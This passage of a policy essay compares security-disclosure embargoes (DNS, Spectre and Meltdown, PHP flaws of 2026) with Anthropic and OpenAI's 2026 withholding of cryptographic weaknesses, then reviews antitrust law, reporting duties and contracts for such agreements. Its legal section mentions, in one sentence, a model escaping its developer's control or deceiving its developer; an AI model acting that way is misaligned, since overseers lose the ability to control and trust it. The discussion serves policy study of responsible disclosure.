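The suppliers kept the flaw secret for more than three months, until the patches were ready. Secrecy was harder after the patches were released, because thousands of outsiders then knew that a serious flaw existed and could compare the old software with the new. Nobody could punish Dullien, who had never joined the agreement. Announcing that a model has a dangerous capability prompts a similar search. DNS operators who installed the patch no longer had to worry about a correct guess, but a correct guess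 about how to bring out a capability in an open-weight model would remain useful for as long as people kept copies of the model.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need next and carrying them out early. In 2017 researchers found that traces left by discarded guesses could expose passwords and other private data. The resulting attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, affected most computers in use.

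Google's Project Zero reported the Spectre flaw on June 1, 2017 to Intel, AMD and Arm, which design competing processors. The group of companies that knew later grew to include the makers of major operating systems and the largest cloud companies. Other researchers independently found Spectre, Meltdown or both that year. Project Zero extended its usual 90-day deadline because the fixes were complicated, and the participants agreed to disclose the flaws on January 9, 2018.

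The developers of the Linux operating system work in public, which made it hard to fix the flaw there without revealing it. In late 2017 outsiders noticed them hurrying to add a large change that would slow computers down, with little explanation. On December 26 an AMD engineer asked them to exempt AMD's processors from the change, explaining that those processors did not allow a certain kind of speculative access to memory. That explanation was a strong clue to the attack. AMD had a commercial reason to ask, because the change would have slowed its products to fix a flaw they did not have.

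On January 2 the technology website The Register reported on the change, and by the next day an outside researcher had reproduced part of the attack. Google and the other companies disclosed the flaws on January 3, six days early.

Many rivals managed to keep this serious secret for seven months. Most of them had products to repair and would have been hurt by an early leak. They also depended on one another for information about future flaws. Because of the secrecy, many people who needed to prepare knew nothing. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke, and smaller cloud companies and operating system developers had to respond without a plan.

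Of the software cases, Spectre comes closest to a finding that nobody can patch. The companies could not change the processors already in people's computers, so they reduced the danger with software, which made some programs slower. Researchers who had read about Spectre kept finding related attacks for years. Even so, the software helped enough to justify withholding the finding until it was ready. A company that withholds a method for producing a dangerous AI capability may have no comparable fix to prepare.

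### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The embargo on the PHP flaws was shorter than the one on Spectre and Meltdown, but AI made it harder to keep. On August 11, Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem to the PHP team. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) is an interview with an engineer who worked on the fixes. Calif had asked this engineer for an urgent meeting because it already had a working attack.

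The PHP Foundation partly blamed the long delay before August on the security team's habit of deciding by consensus. The team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

Close to 100 suppliers eventually joined the embargo, according to a PHP Foundation board member quoted in Barnes's *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026). They needed early access because most websites get PHP from a hosting company or a distributor, which has to prepare its own version of each fix. But any of them could also reveal the secret. As an illustration, if each participant had a 1% chance of revealing it, the secret would get out about 15% of the time with 16 participants and about 63% of the time with 100.

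The group planned to release the patches on October 22. On October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said the company found the flaw itself that night by giving a leading AI model a basic prompt to look for serious flaws in PHP. Chainguard received the full details the next day and helped test the fixes. If Lorenc's account is right, a vague hint was enough for a skilled company to find the flaw within hours.

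There was other evidence that the secret was getting out. On October 17, three days before the leak that the public noticed, Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of the decoy servers it runs to attract hackers. Amazon said in a statement, quoted in Michael Tsai's blog post *PHP2Shell*, that it was unclear how the attacker had obtained the information.

The forum post of October 20 gave the flaws' catalogue numbers and, Poireault notes, the oldest affected version of PHP, which could help an attacker decide where to look. The PHP team moved the release forward to 14:00 UTC the next day. Chainguard released its repaired versions at 07:41, more than six hours before that.

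Lorenc gave three reasons for the decision: Chainguard had found the flaw with little effort, much about the fixes was already public, and other security companies in the group had confirmed attacks. He said that disclosure guidelines allow early release in such a case and that he had told the group immediately. Nils Adermann, who wrote the PHP Foundation's statement, replied that the companies had reported only unsuccessful attempts to attack and that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team.

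Barnes sided with Adermann, arguing that somebody is always probing for flaws, so an embargo that ended whenever this happened would never hold. That seems right as a general rule, but the evidence on October 21 was more serious than ordinary probing. Amazon found several versions of attack code that day, the earliest from around 02:00 UTC, although it couldn't say whether any of them would have worked on real systems. Lorenc's reading of the danger was therefore defensible, but in an example of the unilateralist's curse, Chainguard imposed it on nearly 100 other suppliers, some of whom were still preparing their fixes.

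An embargo that allows early release should specify who decides whether the condition has been met and what counts as evidence of an attack. The public accounts describe criticism of Chainguard but no formal penalty.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported widespread attempted attacks soon after the release, but by October 30 Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that the world had largely averted a wave of website hacks. However, on October 25 researchers at the security firm Dream found signs of a campaign that had taken control of 25 servers, including some in an environment affiliated with the US government.

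The embargo helped limit the damage, because patches were ready within a day of the leak. The flaws were also hard to exploit. According to one explanation collected by Tsai, an attack had to reach the same part of a server's memory several times, which is difficult on a busy website because other visitors' requests interfere. A simpler attack might have done much more harm in the same few hours.

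Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported on November 19 that PHP had fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that existed because an October patch was incomplete.

### Conditions that recur

The table compares the cases. It lists the penalties that participants could realistically have faced, whether or not anyone had written them down.

| Case | Parties | What they agreed | Who could punish | How long it held | What ended it |
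|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two leading teams and several other laboratories | To delay printing and share manuscripts | Nobody | About three weeks at Columbia, never in Paris | Joliot's refusal |
| Fission, 1940 | American physicists and journal editors | To let a committee review papers | Editors, and later the government | More than five years | The end of the war |
| Cryptography papers, from 1981 | The NSA and individual researchers | To seek comments before publishing | Nobody | Case by case during the 1980s | Authors' choices and leaks |
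| H5N1, 2012 | 39 researchers and two journals | To pause research and delay two papers | Funders and governments | A year for research, about six months for the papers | Official reviews |
| DNS, 2008 | 16 people at first, then more suppliers | To patch together and explain a month later | Other suppliers, informally | Over three months, then 13 days after the patches | A correct guess and an accidental post |
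| Spectre and Meltdown, 2017 | Rival chip, software and cloud companies | To disclose on January 9, 2018 | Other companies, by withholding future warnings | Seven months | Clues in public code |
| PHP, 2026 | Several finders and nearly 100 suppliers | To release patches on October 22 | Other participants, informally | Ten weeks | A forum post |

These cases may make agreements look less reliable than they are, because secrets that never came out leave no public record. There are also too few cases to show which condition matters most. Still, the software agreements that held until a patch was almost ready had several things in common.

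Small groups kept secrets more easily, especially at the start. The number of participants usually has to grow as the release approaches, because more companies need to prepare. A leak is therefore most likely in the last days, when it does the least damage. An agreement to withhold an AI finding indefinitely would not have this advantage, because new employees and new rivals would keep learning of the finding long before any release.

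A fixed date helped because each participant knew how long it had to wait and could still expect credit afterwards. The flu researchers had no patch to wait for, but they also set a fixed period, initially promising 60 days. They might have found it harder to agree to a full year at the start.

Everyone involved had a patch to work on while the finding was withheld. They also had a reason to keep it secret, because an early leak would hurt the customers of any company with vulnerable products.

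Future dealings also mattered, because a company that breaks an embargo may hear about the next flaw later than its competitors. In 2017 the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, released a fix for a Wi-Fi security flaw weeks before the public disclosure. Mathy Vanhoef, who had found the flaw, had reluctantly allowed this, but said that OpenBSD would in future receive such warnings closer to the end of an embargo. This penalty works only if the company needs the warnings. Szilard hoped that the fear of missing American results would make Joliot comply, but the French team had little to lose because it was making the same discoveries.

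A jailbreak that works on several companies' closed models meets all four conditions fairly well. Few developers need to know about it, each can prepare a fix and set a date, and all of them will want to hear about the next one. Evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon meets fewer of them. Governments can strengthen their defences, but nobody can say when these will be good enough to make the details safe to publish.

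A dangerous training method may meet only the first condition, and perhaps not for long. The withholding of American fission papers is the best precedent for keeping such a finding secret, but it relied on a common enemy, editors who controlled publication and, eventually, the army.

Szilard also saw that withholding papers would hurt young physicists more than others, because they needed publications to make their names. In a proposal to the government committee, he suggested extra pay for those who held papers back. AI companies could do something similar for researchers whose best work has to stay private, which would give them less reason to leave or to leak it.

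## How Anthropic and OpenAI withheld cryptographic weaknesses in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI separately reached a dangerous result within months of each other, as two teams studying fission had in 1939. This time the rivals withheld it together. Much of what happened is still secret, but most of the public events took place from November 30 to December 5, 2026.

The result concerns public-key cryptography, which protects most internet traffic. Each user has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone can see. The system is secure as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST has approved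 post-quantum standards based on mathematics that should resist one.

### The attack that Anthropic published

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) mentions speculation in late November that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* then reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. According to extracts in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, a blog post by int08h (2026), Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". His list of sensitive problems included those behind RSA, elliptic curves and the post-quantum standards. The list was too broad to reveal much about any one method, but it showed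 that OpenAI took the danger seriously.

On November 30, the day The Information's article appeared, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attack needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that before publishing the work, Anthropic had shown it to the US government and to outside cryptographers known as the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The cryptographers found it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Anthropic said it was now "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

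### The warning of December 2

Two days later the National Security Agency told the owners of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, and it called the threat significant. In a second statement that day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", an assessment made in consultation with the companies. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

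Both statements can be true. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, suggested that the attack might be barely practical and that few organisations could afford to run it. The NSA was also addressing people whose information may have to stay secret for decades, and it warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A weakness that somebody can exploit in five years is a serious problem for data that identifies a spy, but not for most people's shopping records. The agencies didn't explain this, so many readers had to guess which statement to believe.

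Eight technology companies backed the NSA's call the same day. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Tangermann (2026) notes in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that their joint statement closely followed the NSA's wording.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, was much less restrained, writing, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," in a post quoted in ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). He also advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) records that Prince later retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack didn't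 find very clear either.

Late on December 3, NIST (2026) added a short statement that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's results, and it urged organisations to switch to them faster. As Soghoian pointed out, the statement seems to refer to the published lattice attack, so it didn't help anyone who wanted to know about the secret discoveries. Geller reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, while Tangermann announced in a headline that it had.

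Investors reacted as if the danger might be close. The price of Bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, had fallen to a two-year low by December 3, according to Constantin's *Prince* (2026). Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Anyone who knew about the discoveries beforehand could have profited by trading on these movements without publishing the mathematics, so developers who withhold such findings have to guard against insider trading as well as leaks.

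The clearest confirmation came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms now in use and posed no immediate threat. His confirmation matters because it came from outside the US government and the two companies, although it still relied on the NSA's briefing. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported the companies' role on Thursday, December 3, before either had confirmed it.

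### What the joint statement disclosed

On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their findings. The table lists what they disclosed and left out.

| Subject | What the companies disclosed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models | Exact dates, and whether both companies found the same weaknesses |
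| Affected systems | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | The names of the algorithms |
| Cause | Flaws in the underlying mathematics that have always existed | The methods for exploiting them |
| Danger | No immediate threat to the public | What an attack would cost |
| Response | Both will move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, and critical systems earlier | How long they intend to keep the methods secret |

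The companies also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards should slow anyone who would have used Claude or ChatGPT to rediscover the weaknesses, but they don't affect open-weight models and may hinder well-intentioned cryptographers.

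The White House shared the companies' joint statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who called for responsible conduct and reminded the companies of their commitments in the White House Accord. An unnamed official told Caputo and colleagues, "The world is not ending." Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement, but The Rupture Brief reported that it had lost this gain by mid-afternoon. The companies had not said whether the mathematics behind bitcoin was affected.

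### Why Anthropic published one attack and withheld another

Neither company explained in the joint statement why the lattice attack could be public when the other findings could not, but the difference in risk is a good reason. The lattice attack requires a quantum computer that doesn't exist, so publishing it gave attackers almost nothing, and cryptographers can now examine it before the whole internet depends on the new standards. The secret findings concern cryptography that people already use and will need years to replace, so publishing them would leave a very large share of systems exposed.

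Publishing the lattice attack still did some harm, because it cast doubt on the standards the NSA was about to tell everyone to adopt, and for several days people confused the two results. Matishak and Martin wrote on December 2 that it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's published research. Otto presented the NSA's call as a response to that research. A hospital manager who read that AI had weakened the new standards might reasonably have put off moving to them. Anthropic and OpenAI addressed the confusion on December 5 by stating that the results were unrelated, but they could have prevented much of it if they had been free to say so on November 30.

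Some outsiders found the published attack reassuring. Valsorda took it as a sign that the laboratories were examining the new standards and that this was the best attack they had found. But that inference holds only if the companies would have disclosed a stronger one. A company that had found a practical attack on ML-KEM might also have withheld it and published the harmless result. Andy Wang dismissed this possibility in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026), arguing that hiding such an attack would be extremely foolish if foreign models could soon find it. The companies' assurance that their findings don't affect the new standards is better evidence than the published attack, and so is the fact that both companies are moving their own systems to those standards.

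### What outsiders worked out

The NSA did not name a broken algorithm, but it had to tell operators what to replace. Its advisory asked them to look for methods missing from its approved lists, such as elliptic curves other than the large curves P-384 and P-521. RSA with 3,072-bit keys and P-384 were acceptable as temporary measures.

Valsorda published an interpretation the same day, concluding that 256-bit elliptic curves were likely to be broken or much weaker than people had thought. The NSA's examples covered the two most popular families of elliptic curves, P-256 and Curve25519, which both use 256-bit keys, and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of about the same size. They didn't include RSA. The agency had also relaxed its long-standing objection to hybrid systems, which combine old and new methods, apparently because these were the quickest to install. No official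 had mentioned a sudden advance in quantum computers, so the attack was probably one that ordinary computers could run.

Others thought this went too far. According to int08h's summary, Nadim Kobeissi pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommendations a decade earlier, so its absence was weak evidence of a new attack. Garrett explained in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that the agency usually approves only one algorithm of each broad type, and that leaving out the rest doesn't mean they are insecure. Matishak and Martin noted that the guidance contained no claim that anyone had broken the listed methods.

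More clues soon supported Valsorda's view. On December 3, Google's Chrome team announced that from March 15, 2027, the browser would stop trusting P-256 keys held by certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. The security writer Bruce Schneier said he had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers call any method "broken" if it is weaker than its designers promised.

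By December 5 there was speculation that a new algorithm had reduced the security of elliptic-curve keys from half their length in bits to a third, according to *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026). A 256-bit key would then provide about 85 bits of security instead of 128. Each bit doubles the work an attacker must do, so an attack would take roughly 7 trillion times less computation than before. Cook estimated that the energy alone might still cost around $100 million, with a plausible range of $10 million to $1 billion. A 384-bit key would still provide 128 bits of security, which would explain why the NSA continues to accept P-384.

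This account fits the official statements well, since an attack at that price would threaten governments and very rich bitcoin owners long before anyone else. But neither company has confirmed it, and it may fit because somebody built it from public clues. Whether or not it is true, a rival laboratory now has a specific problem to work on and some reason to think it can be solved. The NSA could hardly have avoided this entirely. Without a list, operators would not have known which systems to replace first, and if the list had treated every old method equally, they might have spent scarce time replacing RSA.

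### What is known about the coordination

Both companies reported their findings to the government, and by December 2 the agencies were referring to discoveries by more than one company. By December 5 both companies had published the same text on their websites, with OpenAI putting its own name first in its copy. They had therefore compared at least a general description of what they had found. Neither has said when it learned of the other's result. Their signatures on the eight-company statement don't show when, because a company could support the NSA's guidance without knowing who had prompted it.

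It is also unknown who brought the companies together, since neither they nor the officials have described this step. The government was well placed to do so because it had both reports and could tell each company about the other without passing on any mathematics. Neither company would then have had to risk revealing its secret by asking its rival about it. The companies may equally have spoken directly, perhaps after hearing rumours about each other.

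None of the statements mentions the Frontier Model Forum. Mathematical flaws in outside systems fit poorly into its categories for sharing, so members may not have thought of using the Forum. The December 2 signatories also suggest a different organiser. Five of the eight companies belong to the Forum, but Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle don't, and Meta, which does, didn't sign. The companies seem to have been chosen for their ability to carry out a change of encryption rather than for their Forum membership. The Forum could still have been involved privately.

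The companies said only that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". Caputo and colleagues described the statements of December 5 as coordinated. Neither account shows who first drafted them, whether officials could veto a sentence, or whether either company wanted to reveal more. The public record therefore does not show whether the two rivals agreed to be silent or each separately followed the government's wishes. If each was following the government, either company might end its silence if its relationship with the administration broke down, whatever it had promised its rival.

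Some of the people who know about the weaknesses do seem to face a penalty for disclosing them. Soghoian understood that they had sworn secrecy and that anyone who went public risked losing access to information about the most important event in their field. The same threat of exclusion helps protect software embargoes. Soghoian didn't identify who had made the threat, and it may not apply to the companies, which made the discoveries and don't rely on anyone else for information about them.

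### Criticism and support

Soghoian made the strongest public criticism of the silence, arguing that organisations without reliable information might rush an upgrade as large as the one for the year 2000, but skip the years of planning and testing that one had. Hurried changes can take important systems down, and Soghoian cited the recent failure of a US aviation network as a warning. More information would let organisations replace the weakest systems first. However, the NSA's list already lets them do much of this, and officially naming the algorithm would also make attackers more certain.

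Wang suspected that the NSA had known about the elliptic-curve weakness since at least 2015 and had kept it secret for use in surveillance. That year the agency removed P-256 from its approved list and restored RSA, at a lower level of security than it required of elliptic curves. It also advised suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves to wait for post-quantum methods. Wang noted that the cryptographer Alfred Menezes had the same suspicion. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which counts against this theory, though a British official might not know or disclose what the NSA had found a decade earlier. If the theory is right, the world lost years in which it could have replaced the weak curves without rushing. Soghoian left open whether the NSA had known, but argued that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in decisions to keep such weaknesses secret.

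Others were more favourable, although they mostly supported the change of standards and not the secrecy. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, wrote that people were reading too much into the warnings, which set a strategic priority and didn't signal an emergency. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that the NSA rarely issued such warnings and that ordinary people didn't need to act, because the job fell to those who design systems. Valsorda was frustrated that readers had to decipher the advisory, but he considered its message important and urgent and praised the agency for accepting hybrid systems. The blogger int08h thought the joint announcements seemed like good news, since they suggested a practical relationship between the NSA and AI companies, but also saw in them an admission of possible self-censorship. That recalls the agency's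 review of academic papers in the 1980s.

### Why the silence suited both companies

The rivals agreed to withhold the findings under unusually good conditions. Only two companies are known to have found the weaknesses, and both could report them to the same government. Replacement standards already existed. Both companies also rely on the weak cryptography until they finish moving their own systems off it, so publishing an attack would have put either one at risk. Intel and its competitors were in a similar position with Spectre in 2017.

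The joint statement also removed much of the temptation to publish first. Each company received public credit for a major discovery without revealing the method. The companies withheld the exact dates and so did not say who had found a weakness first, which left less to argue about. A company that had found a dangerous training method would gain much less from a similar announcement, because its rivals would have no replacement to adopt and a strong reason to look for the method themselves.

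The companies have not announced when they will publish their methods. They wrote that they "are not publishing" them, which describes their current practice without committing them to anything. If they move their own systems by mid-2027, they will have less reason to keep quiet, even though most other organisations will still be exposed. A June executive order set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for moving the government's most important systems, and NIST is preparing a faster timetable. If five rivals each had a 20% chance per year of finding the same attack, as in the earlier example, the chance that it stayed secret until the end of 2030 would be about 1%. Wang expected a Chinese model to find it within months to a year.

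The methods would be unsafe to publish even after the change to new standards was complete. New encryption protects only new messages, so anyone who has stored old ones could still use the attack to read them. Digital signatures are easier to deal with, because a forged signature is useless once nobody accepts the old keys. The companies may have to choose between publishing while some stored messages are still sensitive and withholding the methods for decades. The arrangement is evidence that two rivals can agree to withhold findings, but it became public only on December 5, so it is too early to tell whether they can keep to it once one of them has a reason to stop.

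## What could hold developers to an agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced a contract that requires either company to keep its cryptographic findings secret, so it is unclear what one could do if the other published its findings. Rivals who want a firmer agreement need a way to detect and punish a breach. They also have to comply with competition law, which limits what competitors may promise one another.

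### How competition law treats joint silence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and customers or competitors who lose money can sue for three times their loss. Because the section applies only to agreements, six developers who each find the attack on the hospital records system and each decide alone to keep quiet haven't broken it, even if each guessed what the others would do. But a court can examine any promise they make to one another to keep quiet.

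Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. A promise to withhold details of an attack on hospital software until its maker has a patch would probably pass this test, because developers don't normally win customers by publishing such attacks, and the delay makes the software safer.

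An agreement to withhold information is harder to defend when customers want that information. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a group of dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, who wanted to check whether treatments were necessary. The dentists argued that insurers who relied on X-rays alone might refuse to pay for care that patients needed, but the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the agreement was illegal. In April 2025 the European Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million over a cartel whose members had agreed, among other things, not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled. An agreement among AI developers to hide poor safety results would resemble both cases, because it would stop customers from choosing the safer model.

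A good cause does not by itself justify an agreement under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said this decision arguably prevents the authorities from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Developers would therefore do better to show that an embargo improves a product than to argue that their rivalry is dangerous.

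An agreement not to use a dangerous training method would carry the most legal risk, because it limits what companies can build. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case that year. The legal risk is a problem for AI developers because such an agreement is also the hardest kind to police and so most needs enforcement.

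Encouragement from officials offers limited legal protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that the government had known about their scheme and gone along with it, but the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. Similarly, the White House's part in the December 5 statements would not by itself protect Anthropic and OpenAI from a lawsuit, although a suit over unpublished attacks on other people's cryptography seems unlikely to succeed.

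### Why threat data is easier to share

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said in a joint statement that this law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Threat data is usually technical, such as the signature of a malicious file, and reveals little about a company's prices, output or business plans. The agencies said they would look at why companies were sharing, what they shared and how it was likely to affect competition. But the statement only describes how the two agencies intend to use their powers, so a customer could still sue.

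Congress gave companies firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies don't violate competition law by exchanging "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Indicators include security flaws and methods of exploiting them. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, boycotts or the exchange of plans for future competition. Recipients must obey any lawful limits the sender puts on further sharing, which gives an embargo some legal backing.

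The Act was due to expire in September 2025 and lapsed that autumn. Congress then revived it through short extensions, one of which ran until September 30, 2026. Exchanges after that date are protected only if Congress has renewed the Act again, but earlier exchanges remain covered.

Even when it is in force, the Act covers only some hazardous findings. It would cover the hospital attack and probably a jailbreak that makes a model write such attacks, but not a training recipe or evidence that a model can help someone design a pathogen. It also protects sharing information, not agreeing to withhold it. If one developer sends the hospital attack to five rivals, the Act protects that message, but if all six then agree not to tell the hospitals, ordinary competition law applies to the agreement.

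### The campaign for an exemption

In 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted more safety rules and an exemption at the same time.

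Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier that year. Congress was still negotiating the bill in early December.

Coordination carries a legal risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes a suit filed that September, which alleges that the four companies coordinated to slow development and that paying subscribers may have suffered as a result. The allegations are unproven, and they concern a slowdown, which restrains competition far more than withholding an attack does. Still, that difference may not reassure a company's lawyers much when they decide whether its researchers can discuss a finding with a rival.

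Most of the experts the Chamber consulted opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The experts were considering agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so their answers apply even more strongly to narrower agreements about findings. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

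Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to object to a plan they describe. The 2014 statement built on a letter from 2000 about an electricity industry programme for sharing security information. AI developers could describe an embargo procedure in their request without revealing any finding. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs, but a company's lawyers could rely on it to some extent.

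The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and a company that acts within an approved agreement has a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not serve the purpose. These requirements are excessive for withholding a jailbreak, but they might suit a weakness in the cryptography that protects military networks.

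A broad exemption from competition law seems unnecessary for most hazardous findings, because an embargo with a stated reason, a fixed end date and a government recipient is easy to distinguish from a cartel. An exemption written to permit a slowdown might also protect agreements to hide embarrassing results, which the public has good reason to want the law to prevent.

### Duties to report and to publish

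Competition law discourages rivals from agreeing to be silent, and other laws require them to disclose some of what they know. Many of these other laws require disclosure only to an authority, so they conflict with secrecy less than they may seem to.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or warn an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public has no right to see the incident reports, and companies may remove details from published documents to protect public safety or national security.

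Discovering the hospital attack during a test probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law's definition mostly covers actual harm, such as injuries caused by a model that escapes its developer's control, though it also includes certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. But SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A developer might have to include an unreleased model that can break into hospitals, but it wouldn't have to describe the method of attack.

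SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so companies can't protect a secret by lying about it. The law also partly fills the gap that LawAI found in California's older whistleblower law. Employees who work on the most serious risks can now tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

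New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) describes another of the Act's rules, which requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached, or will reach, the threshold for "high impact capabilities". Officials must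 keep the information they receive confidential. Under these rules, a developer that tells only the US government about a dangerous capability may still have to send the Commission a report about the model.

Securities law mainly protects investors. A listed US company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, though the attorney general can allow a delay for national security or public safety. This rule covers attacks on the company's own systems, not flaws it finds elsewhere. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence isn't fraud under the main anti-fraud rule, but that a half-truth can be. A company could therefore say nothing about a dangerous capability, but it would risk a fraud claim if it told investors that its tests had found no serious risks.

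Stock exchanges may add further duties. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes a proposal that would require annual independent reviews of companies' AI risk policies and public reporting on them. The public reports would show whether a company had a sound process for handling dangerous results without disclosing the results.

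Pistillo and Stix made the distinction between authorities and the public central to their proposal. They started from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that the leading developers made in 2024. One was to share with trusted parties, such as their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. Pistillo and Stix wanted developers to report early signs of a dangerous capability as soon as internal tests revealed them. Government AI safety institutes would receive these reports, under tighter security as a model approached an agreed danger level, and pass relevant information to institutes in other countries.

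A developer can comply with nearly all these duties and still keep the working details of a finding from the public. But the duties do little to hold anyone to secrecy. A company can be punished under them for telling the authorities too little, but it usually breaks none of them by publishing the hospital attack.

### Contracts and exclusion

The simplest way to enforce an agreement to stay silent is a contract. Developers could promise not to publish a shared finding before a set date and agree in advance on the damages for a breach. They could send disputes to private arbitration, because a public trial might reveal the finding.

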